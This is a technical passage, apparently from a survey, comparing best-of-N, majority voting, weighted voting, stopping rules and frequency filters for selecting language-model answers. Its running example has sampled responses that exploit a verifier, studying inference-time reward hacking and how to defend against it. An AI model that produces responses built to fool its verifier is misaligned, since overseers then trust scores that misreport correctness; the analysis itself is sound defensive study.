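*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies what majority voting would achieve with unlimited samples and how to get close to that with few. After each sample, its algorithm computes P, the probability that the current leader is the generator's most common answer, given the counts so far. The prior leaves room for answers that have not yet appeared. The algorithm stops sampling when the Bayes factor s × P/(1 − P), where s is the number of different answers seen, passes a chosen level, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum.

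With the settings used in the experiments, three identical answers in a row give a Bayes factor of about 89. If a fourth answer disagrees, the factor drops to between 8 and 9, so a moderately strict threshold would require more samples.

Komiyama and colleagues also describe a 2023 rule by Aggarwal and colleagues that considers only the two leading answers. It models the leader's share of their combined votes with a Beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion. With a uniform prior, a lead of 3 to 0 gives a 93.75% probability that the leader really is more common, and 4 to 0 gives 96.9%. If the rule requires 95%, four identical answers are enough to stop sampling. With one dissenting vote, the leader needs six votes. A fixed vote of 40 samples would use all 40 in both cases.

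None of these rules uses a verifier, so a high score gives an exploit no advantage. Komiyama and colleagues likewise argue that majority voting is robust to reward hacking and that extra samples carry little risk. Accuracy generally rises with the number of votes, though they note a few exceptions.

The shared question is such an exception, because the common wrong answer outnumbers the correct one 40 to 30. Ignoring the rarer answers, the correct one is first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + (4/3)^k), which is 30% for k = 3, 19% for k = 5 and 5% for k = 10. Requiring a larger lead therefore makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Best-of-∞* proves that its algorithm finds the "true majority", meaning the generator's most common answer, as both the Bayes factor level and the maximum number of samples grow without limit, but on this question that answer is wrong.

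Voting across several generators can correct such an error if the generators make different mistakes. Suppose a second generator also gives the correct answer 30% of the time but gives the common wrong answer only 10% of the time. If each sample is equally likely to come from either generator, the correct answer gets 30% of the votes and the wrong one 25%, so a vote over enough samples returns the correct answer. *Best-of-∞* gives a method for choosing what proportion of samples to draw from each generator. On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, voting over unlimited samples would reach 90.0% accuracy with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% with Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, also open, and 93.3% with a mixture of the two. The set has only 30 problems, so adding the weaker model gains one problem.

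### One cap for all questions or several

A single cap is a compromise between questions that need different numbers of samples. Suppose half of all questions are like the shared question, and on the other half only one response in 1,000 is correct, with a score of 0.80, and no wrong response scores above 0.40. More samples always help on the second kind, because it has no exploits.

| N | Shared question | Question with rare correct responses | Average |
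|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 88% | 1% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% | 23% |
| 256 | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 99% | 50% |

Accuracy on each question has at most one peak, but the average rises, falls and rises again. Mixing ordinary questions is enough to produce the shape that Theorem 1 rules out. A search that stopped at the first peak would choose N = 10, which gives 44%. The best single cap in the table, 5,000, gives 50% but loses all accuracy on the shared question. Using N = 10 for the shared kind of question and N = 5,000 for the other kind gives 94%.

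Finding the best cap for an individual question requires already knowing its answer, so in practice a cap is chosen for a group of similar questions, such as a subject or a difficulty level. Each group needs enough calibration questions. Splitting 500 questions into ten groups leaves 50 in each, and at 80% accuracy the standard error of each group's measured accuracy is then 5.7 points. A cap that is off by a factor of two does moderate harm. On the shared question, using a cap of 5 instead of 10 lowers accuracy by 9 points, and using 20 lowers it by 6.

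A stopping rule can adapt the number of samples to each question without sorting questions into groups. With a threshold of 0.75 and a cap of 5,000 samples, it is right on 97% of the shared questions, using about 3 samples per question, and on 99% of the others, using about 990. This works because the same threshold separates correct from incorrect responses on both kinds of question. If the questions with rare correct responses also had exploits in one sample out of 100, the rule would return an exploit on 91% of them.

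### When the generator or the verifier changes

The slides for *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describe HedgeTune as a one-time calibration that works with any generator and any verifier. However, one calibration is enough only for a given generator and verifier. The best cap depends on how often the generator writes correct responses and how often it writes exploits for that verifier, and either rate can change.

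The next table shows variations of the shared question. In each row, the wrong answers that are not exploits have the remaining probability, and all scores are unchanged.

| Change | Best cap | Best-of-N at its best cap | Best-of-N at the old cap of 10 | First score above 0.75, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 88% | 88% | 97% |
| Correct responses rise to 60% | 5 | 94% | 90% | 98% |
| Correct responses fall to 10% | 23 | 73% | 59% | 91% |
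| Exploits rise to 3% | 7 | 75% | 72% | 91% |
| Exploits fall to 0.1% | 16 | 98% | 96% | 99.7% |

A better generator needs fewer samples, because a correct response turns up sooner and each sample after that only adds risk. The old cap does the most harm when the generator gets worse or the questions are harder than those in the calibration set, because sampling then stops well before a correct response is likely to appear. A generator trained on the verifier's scores may produce more correct responses and more exploits, and both changes lower the best cap.

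If a new verifier ranks responses as the old one did, the best cap on the number of samples stays the same, even if the new scores run from 0 to 100, but a score threshold has to be reset. For example, if the new verifier scores correct responses 0.70 and exploits 0.95, the threshold of 0.75 accepts only exploits, although the ranking is unchanged. Vote-based stopping uses no verifier, but a new generator may have a different most common answer.

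Recalibrating for a new verifier takes fairly little work, because the stored responses and their correctness labels remain valid and only the scores need to be recomputed. A new generator, prompt, or sampling temperature requires a new pool of responses, because all three affect how often each kind of response appears.

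## Voting on answers with verifier scores as weights

A cap or a stopping rule protects best-of-N by ending the search before an exploit is likely to appear, whereas with weighted majority voting the samples may include exploits, which the other samples must outvote. Every sample adds weight to its answer, so a single high score matters less as N grows.

### The procedure

1. Draw N responses and score each one with the verifier.
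2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Merge equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, into one group.
4. Add up the scores of the responses in each group.
5. Return the answer with the largest total, breaking ties at random.

The final answer is easiest to extract when the generator marks it. In *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rely on a generator that puts that answer in a box. To decide which answers to merge, Di and colleagues run a program that checks whether two answers are mathematically equivalent.

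Some verifiers, called process reward models, score every step of a solution, but voting requires one weight per solution. Nguyen and colleagues try both the lowest step score and the score of the last step. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 has a weight of 0.3 by the first method and 0.9 by the second.

An answer's total is the number of responses that give it multiplied by their mean score. Ranking answers by their mean or maximum score instead of their total is a very different rule. The table shows a typical batch of 100 samples for the shared question.

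| Final answer | Responses | Sum of scores | Mean score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | **24** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Common wrong answer | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Each scattered wrong answer | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exploit | 1 | 0.95 | **0.95** | **0.95** |

Ranking answers by the sum of their scores selects the correct answer, while ranking by the mean or the maximum selects the exploit. Ranking by the maximum is the same as best-of-N, because the answer with the highest maximum is the one given by the highest-scoring response.

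The mean differs from the maximum only when responses with the same answer get different scores. It averages out the verifier's errors on answers with many responses, but an answer that appears once keeps its single score, so the mean still favors rare answers that the verifier overrated. Di and colleagues rank answers by mean score in the experiments they label best-of-N.

### Why a rare exploit loses

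Suppose the generator gives an answer with probability p, and the verifier's mean score for responses with that answer is μ. About pN of the N samples then give this answer, and their scores total about N × p × μ. As N grows, the total divided by N approaches p × μ, so the answer with the largest p × μ wins.

On the shared question, multiplying each answer's share of the samples by its average verifier score gives 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 for the correct answer, 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the common wrong answer, and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for the exploit. Each scattered wrong answer appears only once, so its total score divided by N goes to zero as N grows. Weighted voting therefore settles on the correct answer, while plain voting settles on the common wrong answer because that answer has the larger share, 0.40 against 0.30.

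If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer's total score divided by N cannot exceed the share of samples that give that answer. An exploit that appears in 1% of samples can therefore total at most 0.01 after dividing by N, even with a perfect score. To beat the correct answer here, the exploit would have to appear in about a quarter of all samples, whereas a single occurrence is enough under best-of-N.

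| Accuracy on the shared question | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 30% | 35% | 35% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Weighted vote | 30% | 58% | 68% | 82% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Best-of-N | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% |

The weighted vote plateaus well above the 88% that best-of-N reaches at its tuned cap, but it needs about 54 samples to match that figure. With ten samples, it is 20 points worse. Best-of-N needs only one correct response and no exploit, while the vote also needs enough correct responses to outweigh the common mistake. For example, if a batch has two correct responses and five with the common wrong answer, the totals are 1.6 and 2.0, so the vote picks the wrong answer.

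### When the common mistake is too common

The weighted vote settles on the correct answer only if that answer's probability times its mean verifier score exceeds the same product for the common wrong answer. The shared question meets this condition because the common wrong answer is only 1.33 times as frequent as the correct one, while the verifier scores correct responses twice as high.

Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.10 and the common wrong answer 0.60, with everything else unchanged. The wrong answer is six times as frequent, and the products are 0.08 and 0.24.

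| Accuracy on the harder question | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 10% | 19% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 10% | 33% | 59% | 70% | 37% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 73% near N = 23. The weighted vote peaks at 21% with three samples, then falls towards zero as the common mistake accumulates votes. Exploits did not cause this decline. More samples cannot help because they only make the vote totals more reliable estimates of the wrong ranking.

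Which rule is more accurate on a whole benchmark depends on how many questions are of the harder kind. If all the others resemble the shared question, a weighted vote over many samples approaches 100% accuracy on those and 0% on the harder ones. Best-of-N with a single well-chosen cap gets some of each kind right, and it overtakes the weighted vote once about one question in six is of the harder kind.

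### Verifiers that pass too many wrong responses

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyse how a verifier's mistakes limit best-of-N. Their verifier only passes or rejects. If a share p of responses is correct, the verifier passes all of them, and it also passes a share α of the wrong ones, then the accuracy of best-of-N tends to

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

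For p = 0.30 and α = 0.69, this is 38%. As with a score threshold, the limit is the share of correct responses among those that pass. If the verifier never passes a wrong response, rejecting some correct ones only increases the number of samples needed to find one that passes.

In their experiments, however, Agrawal and colleagues add up the scores for each answer, and the formula's limit does not apply to that rule. With pass-or-reject scores, a weighted vote returns the answer with the most passing responses. On the shared question, correct responses that pass make up 0.30 of all samples, and responses that give the common wrong answer and pass make up 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.276. Because the wrong responses that pass are split among several answers, the vote's accuracy tends to 100% as N grows, while that of best-of-N tends to 38%.

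The margin is small, though, so false positives still matter. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model, accepted 69% of wrong steps and 95% of correct ones on PRMBench, a test of step-level checking. They retrained it to rank a correct step above a wrong one at the same point in a solution, which lowered the rates to 47% for wrong steps and 87% for correct ones.

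If these rates applied to whole responses on the shared question, the vote would need roughly 20,000 samples to reach 95% accuracy with the original verifier and about 220 with the retrained one. The retrained verifier rejects more correct responses but widens the gap between the correct answer and the common mistake from about 0.01 to 0.07.

### How quickly the vote settles

Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds on accuracy at a given N. For plain voting, let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer and pₖ that of a wrong one. If the correct answer is the most common, then

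accuracy ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²),

where the sum runs over all wrong answers. Each term limits the probability that one wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the correct one. If some wrong answer is more common than the correct one, accuracy is at most exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²), which tends to zero.

On the shared question, this upper bound is 49% at N = 100 and 16% at N = 256. The true accuracies of plain voting are 12% and 3%, so the bound correctly falls as N grows, but it is loose.

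For weighted voting, they assume that the scores for each answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each wrong answer then contributes a term exp(N × F), where F is the smallest value over t > 0 of

p₁(exp(−tμ₁ + t²σ₁²/2) − 1) + pₖ(exp(tμₖ + t²σₖ²/2) − 1).

F is negative whenever p₁μ₁ > pₖμₖ, the same condition as in the large-N argument, so each such term shrinks exponentially as N grows. If a wrong answer has the larger product, a similar expression gives an upper bound on accuracy that tends to zero.

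On the shared question, where all responses of a kind have the same score, F for the common wrong answer is −0.0132, at t ≈ 0.34, and the exploit contributes a negligible term to the bound. The bound guarantees 73% accuracy at N = 100 and 97% at N = 256. The true figures are 95% and 99.5%. If the scores of both answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the guarantee at N = 256 would fall to 93%. Noise in the scores makes the vote settle more slowly but does not change which answer it settles on, because the condition involves only the means.

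For the maximum score, they find that with unlimited samples, accuracy tends to 100% if the correct answer's scores have the widest spread and to zero if any wrong answer's scores have a wider spread. The means and probabilities don't matter, because the widest normal distribution eventually produces the highest values.

This depends heavily on the scores being normally distributed. Suppose correct responses have a mean score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and wrong ones have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Both are equally likely to score above 1.2, which is four standard deviations above each mean, and wrong responses are more likely to exceed any higher score. Scores that high would take tens of thousands of samples to appear, and a verifier that outputs probabilities can't produce them. For bounded scores, Iyengar's formula, which uses the share of correct responses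 in the highest bin, is a better guide to best-of-N.

### The worst case with a perfect verifier

Di and colleagues prove that weighted voting can fail even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Their theorem covers any rule that multiplies an answer's frequency by an increasing function of its score. When the weight is the score itself and the rule returns one answer, the theorem applies if the correct answer has a probability of 20% or less.

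Suppose, as in their hard case, that one answer is half as good as the best one. The best answer has probability 0.20 and true quality 1, and the other has probability 0.80 and true quality 0.5. A perfect verifier scores them 1 and 0.5, so multiplying probability by score gives 0.20 and 0.40. The vote therefore returns the half-good answer, and the regret (the quality lost compared with the best answer) approaches 0.5 as N grows. The proof gives a regret of at least 0.25 for every N ≥ 63.

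This case cannot occur if wrong answers are worth nothing. A perfect verifier then scores the second answer 0, so that answer's total stays at 0 however often it appears. The correct answer wins if it appears even once, so accuracy equals coverage, which is 89% at N = 10. The theorem therefore applies to tasks with partial credit, such as coding tasks where a program can pass half of its tests, but not to questions whose answers are either right or wrong.

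The failure can return if a response with a score of zero gets a positive weight. Plain voting gives every response a weight of 1, so the wrong answer wins by 0.80 to 0.20. The wrong answer also wins if the weight is e raised to the power of the score, because it gets 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 and the correct answer gets 0.20 × 2.72 = 0.54.

For right-or-wrong answers, weighted voting with plain scores also tolerates small verifier errors. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error and p the probability of the correct answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all wrong responses together add at most ε√(1 − p) per sample to the totals, and correct responses add at least p − ε√p. The correct answer therefore outweighs all wrong answers combined, when N is large, if

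ε < p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

The limit on ε is 0.22 for p = 0.30 and 0.08 for p = 0.10. If ε is at most half the limit, the average margin is at least p/2, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability of a wrong result is below exp(−Np²/8). On questions of this kind, weighted voting is therefore scaling-monotonic as Di and colleagues define the term, unlike best-of-N, although their theorem rules this out for weighted voting in general.

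The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the shared question, the verifier's error is 0.31, above the limit of 0.22, yet the vote still settles on the correct answer. On the harder question, the error is 0.35, far above the limit of 0.08, and the vote fails.

### What the experiments have found

According to Di and colleagues, a 2024 study of compute-optimal inference by Wu and colleagues found that weighted voting is more accurate than plain voting. Wu and colleagues also tested best-of-N and two kinds of tree search. Later work has often weighted votes by the generator's own confidence, which requires no second model.

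Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested this with nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. They drew 30 responses per question and averaged the results over 500 random subsets at each N. In their best method, the generator rates its own response 0 or 1, and the weight comes from the probability it assigns to 1.

With this method, a weighted vote over 10 samples was on average as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, and a weighted vote over 5 matched a plain vote over 8.4. Plain votes that had not caught up after 30 samples were counted as needing 31, so the true averages may be higher. On MATH, Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, was more accurate with a weighted vote over 8 samples than with a plain vote over 30.

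Accuracy at equal N rose much less, by 1.6% with 5 samples and 1.1% with 10. Weighting mainly lets the vote settle with fewer samples, which saves compute. The experiment is weak evidence about the accuracy decline, since 30 samples may be too few for rare exploits to matter. A generator may also be highly confident in its own habitual mistakes, which weighting is supposed to hold back.

Nguyen and colleagues tested plain voting, summed scores and maximum scores on MATH-500, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and the Math-Shepherd verifier. They report that accuracy rose from 84.8% with 2 samples to 86.2% with 4, 86.6% with 8 and 86.8% with 16. Accuracy had not started to fall at 16 samples. They give only one figure for each sample count, so the results don't show how the three rules compare.

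They also show one question on which the rules disagree. The correct value of sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4) is 0.09. A plain vote over 16 samples returned −0.09, and a vote weighted by the score of the last step returned 0.09. They chose the example by hand, so it shows that weighting can overturn a wrong majority but not how often it does.

At larger N, Di and colleagues compared plain voting with best-of-N, but not weighted voting. On a set of competition problems, with N from 100 to 2,000, plain voting's accuracy stayed low and best-of-N's tended to fall as N grew. On the easier MATH-500, plain voting did better than best-of-N. This would make sense if the correct answer is usually the most common one on MATH-500 but often isn't on competition problems. Weighted voting should help most on questions where the correct answer is a close second, but we would have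 to measure how many of those a benchmark contains.

Agrawal and colleagues used a weighted vote throughout, so they compared verifiers rather than selection rules. Replacing the original verifier with the retrained one raised accuracy by up to 33% when the system drew independent samples, which suggests that the quality of the weights matters a lot.

### Answers that fail to merge

A mistake in step 3 can make weighted voting choose the wrong answer. Suppose half of the correct responses to the shared question end in "1/2" and the other half in "0.5", and the program treats these as different answers. Each form then has a product of 0.12, less than the 0.16 of the common wrong answer, so the wrong answer wins. To win, one form would need more than two thirds of the correct responses. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't check whether answers match.

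Merging too much is also harmful, because a program that rounds answers before comparing them may group a wrong answer with the correct one. Responses that stop before reaching an answer should not count as a group, or "no answer" could win the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues left out 3 of the 23 tasks in Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, because those 3 needed specially designed answer extraction.

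### The scale of the scores

Adding a constant to every score does not affect best-of-N, but it can reverse a weighted vote. If the verifier added 1 to all its scores on the shared question, the products would be 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.54 for the correct answer and 0.40 × 1.4 = 0.56 for the common wrong one. The wrong answer would win, even though the verifier would still rank the responses in the same order.

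Many reward models output unbounded scores with an arbitrary zero point, and some of these scores are negative. An answer with negative scores loses weight with every additional vote, so the scores need to be converted to a range from 0 to 1 before the vote.

Scores crowded near 1 cause a similar problem. If correct responses scored 0.99 and common wrong ones 0.95, the products would be 0.297 and 0.38, and the weighted vote would give the same result as a plain vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues attribute earlier failures of confidence weighting, including an attempt by Wang and colleagues in their original work on majority voting, to scores that were too similar.

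A verifier's scores can also be well calibrated but useless as weights. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If it gave every response to an easy question a confidence of 0.95 and every response to a hard one 0.05, it would be perfectly calibrated, but all responses to the same question would have equal weight.

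They therefore measure how often a correct response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. Their best method did this 62% of the time and their worst 52%, and the four methods ranked in the same order on this measure as on savings from weighting. The worst method was the best calibrated by one common measure. The verifier on the shared question would score 98.6% on this measure, so weights like theirs are unlikely to produce gains as large as those in the table.

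### Sharpening the weights

Stretching the differences between scores gives the verifier more influence over the vote. One way to do this is to raise each score to a power a before adding. With a = 0, every response has weight 1, so the rule is a plain vote. As a grows, the highest score dominates, and the rule approaches best-of-N.

On the shared question, raising the scores to any power between 0.42 and 19.8 makes the correct answer win with enough samples. At lower powers the common wrong answer wins, and at higher powers the exploit wins. On the harder question, where an ordinary weighted vote fails, the range is 2.6 to 13.4. The fifth power gives the correct answer on that question a product of 0.10 × 0.80⁵ = 0.033, compared with 0.006 for the common wrong answer and 0.008 for the exploit.

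| Accuracy with the fifth power of each score | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared question | 30% | 74% | 93% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Harder question | 10% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 97% |

With this change, the vote is at least as accurate as best-of-N at every N in the table, on both questions. A single exploit still outweighs two correct responses but no longer outweighs three.

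Taubenfeld and colleagues apply an exponential to the confidence scores, so that a response with confidence c has weight exp(c/T), where T is a temperature setting. They then divide by the sum of all weights for the question, which does not change the winner. The result is close to a plain vote when T is high and to best-of-N when T is low. They chose T on a held-out tenth of the data, separately for each model and each way of measuring confidence. With the exponential, voting over ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, compared with 14.8 without it.

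On the shared question, the correct answer wins the vote at large N for T between 0.044 and 1.39. Near the lower end of this range, accuracy still falls temporarily as N grows. At T = 0.05, one exploit outweighs 20 correct responses, so accuracy falls from 88% at N = 10 to 72% at N = 32, just as with best-of-N. It recovers to above 90% by N = 1,000, when there are enough correct responses to outweigh the exploits.

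Another option is to weight each response by the log-odds of its score s, ln(s/(1 − s)). Adding log-odds would be the right way to combine the evidence if there were only two possible answers and each response were independent evidence with probability s of being correct. This justification is weak here because samples from one generator share its systematic mistakes, but the transform does spread out scores near 1. In the example with scores of 0.99 and 0.95, the log-odds are 4.60 and 2.94. The products become 1.38 for the correct answer and 1.18 for the wrong one, so the correct answer wins. Raising the scores to a power above 7 would also make the correct answer win.

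Log-odds weights have two weaknesses. First, a score of 1 gets infinite weight, which turns the vote back into best-of-N, so scores need an upper limit such as 0.99. Second, scores below 0.5 get negative weights. If correct responses to a question score 0.45, each one subtracts 0.20 from the correct answer's total, and at N = 100 about 30 of them bring it to −6. A wrong answer that appears once with a score of 0.20 has a total of −1.39 and beats it. Setting negative weights to zero prevents this, but it also leaves the correct answer to such a question with no weight.

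The power, the temperature and any limits on scores need calibrating at the N that the system will use. At T = 0.05, a calibration run with ten samples per question would show 88% accuracy and no sign of the fall that begins at slightly larger N.

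## Keeping only frequent answers before the verifier chooses

Best-of-Majority, the agreement filter of Di and colleagues, first drops every answer that appears too rarely. The verifier then chooses among the rest by score alone, instead of by the product of frequency and score.

### The procedure

1. Draw N responses and group those that end in the same final answer.
2. Divide the size of each group by N to get the answer's frequency.
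3. Discard every answer whose frequency is below a threshold α.
4. Score the remaining answers with the verifier.
5. Return the one with the highest score. If the task accepts k submissions and counts the question as solved when any of them is correct, return the k highest.

The rule is best-of-N when α = 0 and majority vote when α is so high that only the most common answer remains. The verifier doesn't have to score the discarded answers, which saves some compute.

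The algorithm returns nothing if every answer falls below the threshold, as would happen if 100 samples all gave different answers. A working system needs a fallback for this case, such as returning the most common answer.

### A 5% threshold on the shared question

The exploit makes up 1% of samples and the correct answer 30%, so a 5% threshold separates them once N is large enough to measure their frequencies reliably. The table also covers the harder question, where a weighted vote fails. On that question, the correct answer has probability 0.10 and the common wrong answer 0.60.

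| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared question, 5% filter | 30% | 73% | 88% | 96% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Shared question, best-of-N | 30% | 73% | 88% | 72% | 37% | 8% |
| Harder question, 5% filter | 10% | 33% | 59% | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Harder question, best-of-N | 10% | 33% | 59% | 70% | 37% | 8% |
| Harder question, weighted vote | 10% | 19% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

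On the harder question, the common wrong answer easily passes the filter, but after that it no longer matters that it is six times as frequent as the correct one. The verifier scores the correct answer 0.80 and the wrong one 0.40, so it picks the correct answer.

Up to N = 20, the filter removes nothing, because a single sample is at least 5% of the total. Accuracy on the shared question therefore falls from 88% at N = 10 to 82% at N = 20, the same as with best-of-N. At N = 21 an answer must appear at least twice to pass, and accuracy jumps to 98%. It falls to 94% at N = 40, then rises to 99% at N = 41, where an answer must appear at least three times. These dips shrink as N grows.

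To keep accuracy from falling as N grows, the threshold has to be a fixed share of the samples, set above the exploit's probability. A fixed count only delays the decline. If the rule kept every answer that appeared in at least two samples, exploits would pass more often as N grew, and accuracy on the shared question would be only 27% at N = 256.

### Why the sample count drops out

The guarantee depends on how often the generator gives the correct answer. Di and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient C*, which is 1 divided by the probability that a single response is correct. C* is 3.3 on the shared question and 10 on the harder one. Unlike coverage, it does not change with N.

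Verifier error ε, the root-mean-square error defined earlier, is averaged over the generator's responses, so it allows large errors on rare answers. An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to ε², so its error can be as large as ε/√q. With ε = 0.05, the verifier's error is at most 0.09 on an answer that makes up 30% of samples, but it can reach 0.5 on one that makes up 1% and 1 on one that makes up 0.25%.

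Best-of-N loses accuracy as N grows because larger samples include rarer answers, which the verifier may score less accurately. The filter removes rare answers before the verifier chooses, whatever the value of N.

For the proof, Di and colleagues set α = 3/(4C*), which is three quarters of the correct answer's probability. With enough samples, the filter then almost certainly keeps every answer at least as common as the correct one and drops every answer less than a quarter as common. The resulting bound is

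regret ≤ ε_opt + 2ε√(C*/k) + 5C*·exp(−N/(32C*)),

where ε_opt is the verifier's error on the correct answer. The second term bounds its error on the best of the k returned answers. The third bounds the chance that the measured frequencies mislead the filter. Only the third contains N, and it shrinks as N grows. For best-of-N, by contrast, they prove that the worst-case regret grows in proportion to ε√(N/k) until it reaches a constant.

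If the correct answer has probability 0.30 and ε = 0.05, the bound guarantees about 72% accuracy with one submission and roughly 800 samples. On the shared question, where the actual error is 0.31, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although the filter is almost always right. The rule is scaling-monotonic, which allows dips like those above.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the same reasoning gives a sharper condition. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, and let N be large. A wrong answer that survives makes up at least a share α of the samples, and it has to score at least as high as the correct answer to win. If both score s, they contribute at least αs² + p(1 − s)² to ε². The smallest value this can take is αp/(α + p), so the filter's accuracy tends to 100% whenever α is below p and

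ε² < αp/(α + p).

For p = 0.30, this tolerates a verifier error of 0.21 at α = 5% and 0.36 at α = 22.5%, the α used in the proof. The tolerated error approaches zero as α does.

A higher threshold thus works with a worse verifier, but it needs more samples because the correct answer's frequency is more likely to fall below it by chance. On the shared question, a threshold of 22.5% gives 62% accuracy at N = 10 and 95% at N = 100, while a threshold of 5% gives 88% and 99.7%.

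No rule can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The proof uses 2k answers with equal probabilities and equal scores, only one of which is the best. Any rule that submits k of them misses the best one at least half the time on average, however it uses the counts and scores.

### When the filter fails

Suppose the exploit on the shared question makes up 12% of samples instead of 1%, with fewer scattered wrong answers. It then passes a 5% threshold and has the highest score, so filtering by frequency gives an accuracy below 1% at N = 100. Best-of-N reaches 49% at its best cap, N = 4. A weighted vote still picks the correct answer, because the exploit's share times its score is 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.11, against 0.24 for the correct answer.

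A threshold of 20% would lead to the correct answer on this question, but it would discard the correct answer to the harder one. The filter treats all surviving answers alike, so an answer with 6% of the samples can beat one with 60% if the verifier chooses it. That matters most where the vote is already reliable. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, a plain vote was right on 99.7% of the GSM8K questions where most but not all samples were correct, while the verifier was right on 92.7%.

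The filter also fails if the correct answer is rarer than the threshold. When the correct answer makes up 3% of samples, the common wrong answer 60% and the exploit still 1%, the 5% filter is right 18% of the time at N = 100 and 5% at N = 256, because more samples make it more certain to discard the correct answer. Best-of-N reaches 48% accuracy near N = 46. Stopping at the first score above 0.75 gives 75%, because three in four responses above that score are correct.

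The filter can also drop a correct answer when equivalent forms of it are counted separately. If the correct answer to the harder question is split into three equally common forms, each has 3.3% of the samples, and the filter drops all three. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents voted on their next action on a web page. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. A frequency threshold would depend on the same counts.

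### What the experiments found

Di and colleagues generated responses with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used AceMath-7B-RM, a math reward model, as the verifier. They drew 2,000 responses per problem on GSM8K and 500 per problem on MATH-500 and the 30 competition problems of AIME24. They scored each answer by averaging the verifier's scores for the responses that gave it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with one submission unless stated otherwise.

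| Threshold | Samples needed out of 500 | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME24 | AIME24, ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best-of-N) | 1 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.3% | 2 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| 0.7% | 4 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| 1.1% | 6 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| 1.5% | 8 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | – | 86.4 | 82.7 | 36.7 | 60.0 |

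The filter stays close to the better of the two older rules, best-of-N and the vote. On MATH-500, the strictest threshold solves 19 more problems than best-of-N but only 5 more than the vote. On AIME24, the best thresholds solve 17 problems, compared with 16 for best-of-N and 11 for the vote.

On GSM8K, the filter beats both, by 2.6 and 3.5 points. Those margins are probably 9 and 12 problems, since the GSM8K percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 341, not out of the full test set of 1,319. The filter's results also use the best of five thresholds compared on the test problems, which slightly inflates its advantage.

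The column for ten submissions shows that the correct answer is sometimes too rare to pass the filter. Removing other answers can only improve the correct answer's rank, so if it is among the ten highest-scored answers and passes the filter, the rule submits it. The number of problems solved fell from 22 to 18 as the threshold rose to 1.5%. On at least four of the 30 problems, therefore, the verifier ranked the correct answer in its top ten, but fewer than 8 of the 500 samples contained it.

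In a test on AIME24 with N from 100 to 2,000, Di and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5%. At N = 100, they used 1.5% because 0.5% would be half a sample. From N = 200 on, the filter was more accurate than both other rules. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a slow decline in accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

The overall conclusion was the same with a weaker verifier, InternLM2-reward, which its developers did not train specifically for mathematics. With a smaller generator, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the filter matched best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on the other two sets. The tests don't show that the extra samples were worth drawing, because none compares the filter with best-of-N at a sample cap tuned on separate questions.

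### Letting only the top-scored samples vote

Cobbe and colleagues had already combined verifier scores and answer frequency in 2021, but in the opposite order. They ranked the samples by verifier score and returned the most common final answer among the top-ranked ones. Keeping only the top sample is best-of-N, and keeping all of them is a plain majority vote. The best number to keep was 3 to 5 out of 100 samples and about 30 out of 3,200.

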